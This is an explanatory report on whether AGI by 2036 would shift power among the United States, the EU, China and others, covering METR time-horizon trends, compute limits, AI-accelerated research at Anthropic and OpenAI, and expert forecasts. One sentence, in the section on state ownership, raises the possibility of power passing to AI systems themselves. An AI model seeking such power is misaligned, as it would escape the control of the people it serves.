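# Would AGI within a decade change the balance of power between the United States, the European Union and their competitors?

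## The claim, its terms and its steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Many officials, researchers and AI developers expect such systems by about 2036. They also expect the states that own AGI to grow richer and better armed than the rest, which will have to accept the owners' terms. This claim mainly concerns the United States, China and the European Union, though the United Kingdom, the Gulf states, Russia and India could also affect the result.

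### Who makes the claim

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, supplied the part about timing in a May 2025 budget speech, reprinted by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY). She said that when governments negotiated the EU's current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." She was arguing for a more flexible budget, since the EU commits 90 per cent of the current one in advance.

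More than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Their letter, reproduced on the Czech blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), cites a Commission disclosure that her evidence consisted of statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies sell AI or the chips that run it. The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that AI was progressing faster than earlier forecasts. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the same speculation has already entered policy through the Commission's AI Continent plan. The complaint about sources is fair, but the executives' commercial interest is only a reason to give their statements less weight. It does not show that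 they are wrong, so the timing has to be judged on separate evidence.

Von der Leyen's claim was about arrival and left out geopolitics, whereas the White House emphasises power and says little about dates. In his opening to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump says that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power" and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On the plan's official web page, the US government describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. None of these passages mentions AGI, and the geopolitical claim they make does not depend on it.

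*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, finds it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and concludes that it could fundamentally alter how economic and military power is distributed. It also warns against assuming that AGI will inevitably bring economic growth or military upheaval.

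### What counts as AGI

The definition above comes from Negele and colleagues, who also collect other definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", which arguably includes most physical labour. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, describes AGI as equalling or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind prefers a scale of levels, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measure AGI against the mental versatility of a well-educated adult. Two people who disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2036 may really be disagreeing about whether it must be able to do physical work.

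Negele and colleagues bring order to this with four milestones, and each bears on a different kind of power.

*Automated AI research* means that AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and do it better than most human experts. This produces no goods or weapons by itself, but a developer whose systems speed up work on their successors might turn a small lead into a large one. This milestone therefore matters most for how long a lead lasts.

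Automated science means AI systems that match or exceed people in every part of research that requires no physical work: reviewing literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, telling humans how to run them and interpreting the results. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacentre" and thinks it could compress years of progress into months. The benefit to a state would be new weapons, and new technologies that other states have to buy.

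*Automated cognitive work* is the milestone at which AI systems can do the complex mental tasks of the whole economy, including those that rely on know-how nobody has written down. Of the milestones, it is the closest to the working definition of AGI, which requires AI to do most of this work but not all of it. Reaching it would affect output, tax revenue and the desk work of armed forces, such as intelligence analysis, logistics and planning.

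*Automated work of every kind.* Robots take over physical labour as well. Shipyards and munitions plants could then expand without finding more workers, and population would no longer limit what a country can produce or how large a force it can field.

Negele and colleagues suggest that the milestones could arrive in this order because AI tends to improve fastest where success is easy to check and data are plentiful. If so, AI might change the work of weapons laboratories well before its effects appear in national accounts.

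In Negele and colleagues' explanation of very fast growth, human labour limits output today, and machines would lift this limit if they could do all the work humans do at lower cost. That work includes laying bricks and assembling shells, which AGI need not be able to do under their own working definition. One can therefore accept that AGI will arrive by 2036 and still doubt explosive growth (often put at 10 per cent a year or more), since the tasks that still need human labour could limit overall growth.

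AGI is distinct from both transformative AI and superintelligence. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. AGI could exist for years without being transformative if firms and ministries were slow to use it, and a system that could do little except science might be transformative without being AGI. *Superintelligence* refers to hypothetical systems that would vastly exceed even the most capable humans across all domains. Evidence that AGI is close is not enough to support an argument that depends on superintelligence.

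### Power as a ratio

The balance of power is the relative economic, military and coercive capacity of states. Suppose one state has an output of 100 and its rival 50, and AI doubles both. Their citizens are much better off, but the ratio is still two to one. If AI doubles only the larger state's output, the ratio becomes four to one, even though the rival's output hasn't fallen.

The same arithmetic applies to real economies. US output is about 1.4 times that of the EU. If both grew at 10 per cent a year for ten years, each would reach about 2.6 times its present size and the ratio would not change. If the United States grew at 10 per cent a year and the EU at 2 per cent, US output would end up about three times that of the EU. So a forecast of how much AGI adds to world output is not enough to predict who gains power.

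Ratios can also mislead. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) calculates that the United States spent 2.8 times as much on its military as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times in 2024. Part of this narrowing is real, since Chinese spending rose by 7.4 per cent. But American spending fell mainly because Washington cut financial military aid to other countries. SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's own spending, so the change in the ratio overstates how much the two armed forces converged.

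### The argument in six steps

Written out, the argument goes like this.

1. AGI arrives by the end of 2036.
2. It greatly raises economic output, because machines take on work that a limited supply of people does now.
3. It greatly raises military capacity, for instance through faster weapons research, better planning and large numbers of autonomous systems.
4. A few states own most of it. Their companies build the leading models, and they hold most of the compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI.
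5. Their lead lasts. Rivals cannot copy, steal or rebuild the technology before the owners have turned it into wealth or force.
6. The owners can deny access to others, or set the terms on which others get it.

Either the economic step or the military step would be enough to change the balance of power. A government might keep AGI out of most offices to protect jobs but let its defence ministry use it freely, and so gain military strength without an economic boom. Firms could equally adopt AGI quickly while the army buys it slowly. Economic growth can also raise military spending. A state that keeps defence spending at 3 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) doubles its defence budget when its economy doubles, without anyone deciding to arm.

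The other steps form a chain, so the conclusion is less likely than any single step. A lasting shift through the economy alone needs arrival, higher output, concentrated ownership and a lasting lead. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones held (an invented figure, to show the structure), the chance of all four would be 0.41. Adding military use as an independent alternative to higher output, at the same odds, would raise the result only to 0.49. The real gain would be smaller because the two routes are not independent. AGI that disappointed in civilian use would probably disappoint in war too.

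Unequal ownership is the most common reason for expecting unequal gains, but states with identical access could still gain unequally if some put AI to use faster. This spread of a technology into everyday use, as distinct from its invention, is called diffusion. Experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) doubted that China would produce major breakthroughs, but thought it might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its workflows and weapons.

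States also "own" AGI only in a loose sense, because private companies build most frontier models, the most capable at a given date. In one of Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, American companies stay in charge of development, and in another the US government seizes control of it. AGI is on American soil in both, but the government has direct command of it only in the second. The six steps assume that a state can direct what its companies own and that people stay in control of the systems. Negele and colleagues take seriously the possibility that power would pass to individuals or to the AI systems themselves.

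Countries that control access to AGI could use their wealth to coerce others. Negele and colleagues describe a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which many economies rely on foreign systems for their growth. If the makers sold to everyone at an ordinary price, the takers would grow too, and the ratio between their economies might hardly change. But the makers could still threaten to stop selling, and a taker that had reorganised its economy around foreign AI would have to weigh that threat in any dispute with them.

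A smaller shift in the balance of power does not require AGI. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) sees growing divergence between countries that benefit from AI and countries that it bypasses. In October 2026, 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of global growth, down from 54 in April. The war in the Middle East also contributed to this narrowing, by keeping oil above $100 a barrel and hurting energy importers. Growth upgrades went especially to suppliers of AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. None of the four is a leading owner of frontier models, which suggests that countries can also gain by supplying the owners.

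### The starting balance

The *United States* has the largest economy at market exchange rates and by far the largest military budget, and its government considers leadership in AI strategically essential. *China* aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its Politburo discussed AGI as early as April 2023, though Negele and colleagues observe that Chinese officials talk more about economic benefit than about winning a race. The *European Union* has an economy about the size of China's, but its members run separate armed forces, so adding up their military budgets overstates what they can do together.

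Each of the remaining actors has its own assets. The *United Kingdom* says it wants to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker" and has a £31bn investment partnership with American technology companies. Among the *Gulf states*, the United Arab Emirates is investing in compute to diversify away from oil, and its state-backed fund MGX is a main funder of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. *Russia* has a small economy for a great power, and its power comes from its nuclear weapons and an army at war. *India* is the fastest-growing large economy and has the fifth-largest military budget.

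The table combines SIPRI's defence figures with the IMF's GDP projections of October 2025. It takes the American and European projections from StatisticsTimes' *United States vs EU economy* (2026), and those for China, India and Russia from Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*.

| | GDP, 2026 ($tn) | Defence spending, 2025 ($bn) | Defence as share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
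| United States | 31.8 | 954 | 3.1% |
| European Union | 22.5 | at least 425 | about 2.0% |
| China | 20.7 | 336 (estimate) | 1.7% |
| India | 4.5 | 92 | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | about 3.7 (2025) | 89 | 2.4% |
| Russia | 2.5 | 190 (estimate) | 7.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | about 1.3 (2025) | 83 (estimate) | 6.5% |

SIPRI publishes no EU total, so the $425bn is the sum for the 13 member states among the world's 40 largest spenders. Its share of GDP uses the World Bank's 2025 figure of $21.2tn for EU GDP, from Trading Economics' *European Union* (2026). The British and Saudi GDP figures come from dividing SIPRI's spending figures by its figures for spending as a share of GDP. The projections are slightly out of date because they assume world output of $123.6tn in 2026, while the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives $126.3tn.

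The choice of exchange rate matters more than any of this. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices between countries, China's economy is $11.7tn larger than America's, according to StatisticsTimes' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026), and the EU's is nearly as large as America's. Market rates are the better guide to what a state can import, such as advanced chips, while parity is better for what it pays for at home, including soldiers and, in China's case, most weapons. The table therefore probably understates China's military effort.

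The balance of power will shift even before AGI arrives. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* gives growth forecasts for 2027 of 2.3 per cent in the United States, 1.4 in the EU, 4 in China and 7 in India. If those rates held for ten years, with exchange rates and relative prices unchanged, China's economy would go from 65 to about 77 per cent of the size of America's, and America's from 1.4 to about 1.5 times the size of the EU's. These forecasts already include today's AI investment. The effect of AGI is the difference it makes to this trend, whether by adding to it or reversing it.

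## Whether measured AI progress points to AGI by 2036

The first step in the six-step argument is that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and the main evidence for it is a set of measured trends. On software tasks with checkable answers, AI would be able to handle year-long projects well before 2036 at its current rate of improvement, and even at its older, slower rate. This progress is much less certain to carry over to ordinary work, where instructions are vague and no program can check the result.

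### How METR measures progress

The most widely cited trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and set the success rate at 50 per cent.

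They began by timing people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, some short and others lasting hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers recorded how often each model succeeded. Finally they fitted a curve for each model, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The formula doesn't include how long the model works, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

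The same curve gives the horizon at stricter success rates. If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, fits this ratio. Its horizon is roughly 16 hours at 50 per cent, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and 4 hours at 80 per cent, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

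The table gives horizons at 50 per cent. The first four rows come from METR (2026), and the Claude Opus 4.6 row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
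| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | about 16 hours | – |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. As Lee explains, to locate a model's horizon METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. Mythos Preview was at the edge of what the collection could measure, and METR warned that measurements in that range are noisy. Another weakness is that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a human eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

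METR has since added much longer tasks, and it published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

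### How fast the horizon doubles

The estimated speed depends on the starting date, the tasks and the software that runs the tests. METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With its previous, smaller collection of tasks, it had estimated 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. When METR switched software, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on identical tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. The newest figure, which Faisal also takes from The Information, is a doubling about every 3.6 months.

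Another problem with the apparent speed-up is that METR's curve treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

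GPT-4 started at the bottom of this flat stretch and its successors crossed it in 2023 and 2024, so any doubling time that includes those years probably exaggerates progress. But the horizon has since grown from three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about forty hours in November 2026, doubling roughly every four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but it suggests that the flat stretch doesn't fully explain the fast growth.

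### Extending the line

If AI can complete 40-hour tasks half the time in November 2026, task length would have to double another 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028. At the older rate of one every seven months, they would do so in early 2030. They would miss the end of 2036 only if the doubling time lengthened to more than 21 months, three times the older figure.

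The choice of one-year tasks as the threshold matters little. Ten-year tasks would need another 3.3 doublings, which would add one year at the fast rate and two at the slow one.

The calculation also depends on three other assumptions, which matter far more. Progress must stay exponential, developers must keep finding the inputs to sustain it, and a model that completes year-long software projects half the time must also be able to do most other cognitive work. The last assumption is by far the weakest, because lawyers and logistics officers, for example, have to succeed much more than half the time.

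### Other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which may make it more representative than a single test. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

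Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's recent figures. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it is weak confirmation because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

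Tests that experts design to be very hard have also stayed hard for less time than one might expect. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that between January and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 per cent. On FrontierMath, whose problems take specialists hours or days, the best score rose from about 10 to about 25 per cent. Newer models have since scored well above these levels. The gains came largely without bigger training runs, which bears on whether AI developers are about to run out of anything they need.

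### Whether the inputs will run out

Progress in AI comes from compute, data and algorithms. Negele and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms halve every eight months the compute needed for a given result, a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about fourteenfold a year in "effective compute", close to the fifteenfold that Negele and colleagues cite.

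#### Compute

The case for a slowdown is that fivefold growth soon runs into physical limits. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Power companies and equipment makers may not keep up, and power shortages reportedly delayed several data centres due in 2025. Larger expansions also take longer, because a company going from 1,000 to 10,000 chips may only need to buy servers, while one going from 100,000 to a million may need to build power plants.

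Companies have so far found ways round each shortage. They have revived nuclear plants, run data centres on mobile gas generators, taken over old cryptocurrency mines and spread single training runs across several sites. OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Hyperion, each planned at 5 gigawatts, should provide for roughly two more generations of models. In the main projection that Negele and colleagues rely on, growth could continue at about its present pace until 2030, with power a tighter constraint than chips. Experts they cite expect training runs of 10^29 operations before then, about 1,000 times the largest of late 2025.

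Investment is harder to predict than electricity supply. If customers adopt AI slowly, investors may want a return on the last round of data centres before paying for the next, and compute would grow more slowly even with plenty of power.

A complete stop to compute growth in 2030 is an extreme case, but it shows how much progress depends on compute. If only algorithms kept improving, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of fourteenfold, about 40 per cent of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons followed effective compute, their doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 18. Progress could be slower still, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

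#### Data

By late 2024 developers were already training on most of the high-quality text on the internet, and some experts expected a "data wall" to slow progress. Negele and colleagues think those experts may have been partly right, because the returns to pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate existing text, may well have fallen.

Developers responded by putting more compute into *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning as it goes. A checker then scores each attempt. The checker may be a program that runs the model's code or another AI model that grades the answer. Training on the differences between good and bad attempts teaches the model to recognise promising approaches early and abandon the others. The model in effect generates its own training data, so the supply is limited by compute and available checkers rather than by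 how much people have written.

This explains why Bengio and colleagues could report large gains without larger training runs, and where the gains are likely to stop. A compiler can check code, but nobody has a quick check for whether a research direction was worth choosing or a diplomatic strategy was wise. Skills may also transfer poorly. For example, Negele and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant trained on American tax returns might struggle with European ones. Developers hope to overcome these limits with agents that keep learning from experience and with simulated worlds such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, but both are at an early stage.

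A shortage of training data no longer looks likely to halt progress in mathematics and programming, but a shortage of reliable feedback could hold back much of the work that AGI must, by definition, be able to do.

#### Algorithms

Algorithmic progress has no known limit, but it isn't guaranteed to continue. Much of it comes from steady refinement, and some from occasional breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One argument is that researchers will use up the easy ideas, as they have in older fields, and each further gain will take more effort. The usual reply is that AI systems will soon do the research themselves, which will enormously increase the effort available.

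### AI systems that do AI research

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how recursive self-improvement (RSI) would work. If a company can hand much of its coding and experimentation to an AI model, it can build the next model sooner. That model takes over more of the work, so the company can build the one after it sooner still.

When AI does AI research, progress accelerates only if research speeds up faster than improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every improvement takes the same amount of research, the second generation arrives after six more months and the third after another three, so any number of generations would fit into two years. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, every generation still takes twelve months.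 These numbers are invented, but they show that AI can do most of the research without progress accelerating.

#### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

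A company-wide doubling is much less than the gain Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls, where they estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but the two figures can be reconciled, because the parts of a project that AI cannot yet do limit how fast the whole project goes. If AI made half of a research project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

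One reason to discount the 1.9 is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. Critics also question how independent METR can be when its access depends on the company's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

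METR acknowledged that growth in its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low, Infobae reports, which would make later growth look like an acceleration. Naam thinks much of the improvement in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with rivals, and he cites a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

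Estimates of the acceleration have risen, however, with newer models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own documents put it at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and that METR reached 1.9 after adding unreleased models. Anthropic's public estimates have also tended to be low. METR found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

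AI progress has probably accelerated, though by an uncertain amount. An acceleration within METR's range, a factor of 1.3 to 3, would bring AGI closer if it lasted. It does not yet show that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

#### The evidence from OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These averages cover widely varying results, as agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the software that serves models to users.

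OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the researchers attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to people.

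The same article reports that agent work per researcher rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days for every day the researcher worked. Meanwhile, OpenAI's version of the capabilities index was rising at 16.4 points a year, only 17 per cent faster than Epoch's figure of 14. The indices and periods differ, and much of the extra work is too recent to have affected a finished model. Still, the pace of progress has so far changed only modestly, as one would expect if ideas, judgement or compute for experiments were limiting it.

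#### Where AI researchers fall short

METR tested this more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up training further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no verified gains, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

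From these results METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human gives better value for money than an AI agent. It ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But the contest started from an already highly optimised program, which left little room for improvement, and newer models might do better.

The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on week-long coding tasks alongside failure at designing evaluations is what one would predict from reinforcement learning that depends on automatic checking.

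### From benchmarks to work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time-horizon trend shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR scores its tasks automatically, which excludes most work that requires a value judgement. None of the tasks involves other agents who might cooperate or compete, few penalize mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of its peers. The differences from real work are serious, and METR has been open about most of them. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because companies have begun to publish results from real work, and these also show improvement, though from a much lower starting point.

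Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80 per cent success on real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert index scores into METR-style horizons are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. People at METR expected some gap because their human times come from capable programmers new to the problem. Someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, but the measured gap is several times larger than that.

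Reaching a working year from 16 minutes, instead of from 40 hours, takes 12.9 doublings. That would put AGI in late 2030 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in mid-2034 if each takes seven. If the growth of compute stopped at the end of 2030 and the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, as in the extreme case above, the mid-2034 date would slip to 2039. Even without such a stop, a doubling time longer than about nine and a half months would delay AGI past 2036.

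So the crucial question is how fast performance on real work is improving, and the evidence conflicts. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 23 per cent on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could handle at that modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

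Both can be true if agents are getting better at completing long tasks some of the time without becoming dependable on short ones. This matters for economic and military use because a researcher can run an agent several times and keep the best result, but a payroll office or an air-defence unit cannot. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so the trend may partly reflect those choices.

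Even a dependable agent would lack some of what makes employees useful. Much office work depends on unwritten knowledge that people acquire by doing the job. Negele and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic's Claude could do hours of programming that would challenge a junior engineer, yet could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Models have improved since then, but learning on the job remains an open research problem. Lee adds that workplace goals change during a project, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done the work well.

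AGI as defined here does not have to do physical work, so slow progress in robotics is no reason to expect it later. Robots have lagged well behind, and human operators often control them in impressive demonstrations. None of these trends is enough to show that AGI will build ships or dig trenches by 2036.

Taken together, the measurements make AGI by 2036 a serious possibility and arguably the more likely outcome, but they are far from enough to show that it will happen. The software trend would have to slow a great deal for AGI to arrive later than 2036, but even a slight slowdown in progress on judgement and reliability would delay it past then, and nobody has measured that progress for long enough to know its rate.

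### Decisions to slow down

Anyone who extends a trend line also assumes that developers will keep trying as hard as they can. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

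The autumn's figures show little sign of a lasting slowdown, whatever the companies held back. Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though according to Infobae, METR had little confidence in this forecast. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62 per cent between September and October. The clearest change was in what people worked on at OpenAI, where documented effort on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September. Much of that growth followed the company's response to a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

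A longer halt would matter more on slower paths. If AI would otherwise be able to complete year-long software tasks by early 2030, two years without progress would delay that to early 2032, still well before the deadline. On the slower path that starts from real research work, the same halt would move the date from mid-2034 to mid-2036, only months before the deadline.

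## What forecasters expect and why their dates differ

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades. The head of Google DeepMind expects it by 2028 or 2029, a panel of experts gives a median date of 2050, and one survey question produced a date of 2098. Much of this spread arises because people are forecasting different things. The rest is real disagreement about whether recent progress will continue and whether today's methods lack something essential.

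### The current forecasts

Surveys of experts tend to give the latest dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, and on superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

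People who build AI or follow it closely tend to expect AGI sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has moved its forecasts earlier three times this year: by more than a year in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and again in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives later dates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

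Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has shortened his forecast even faster. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, in May he suggested about 2030, and in October he said two to three years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already given an estimate of two to three years in January 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

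The table lists these alongside the window from Negele and colleagues and the dates from two questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The Metaculus dates come from its July 2026 question list.

| Source and date of forecast | Who made it | What would have to exist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts | AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
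| Same survey | Superforecasters | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, from Portfolio | Published AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey | Published AI researchers | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
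| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 users | A general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | An automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
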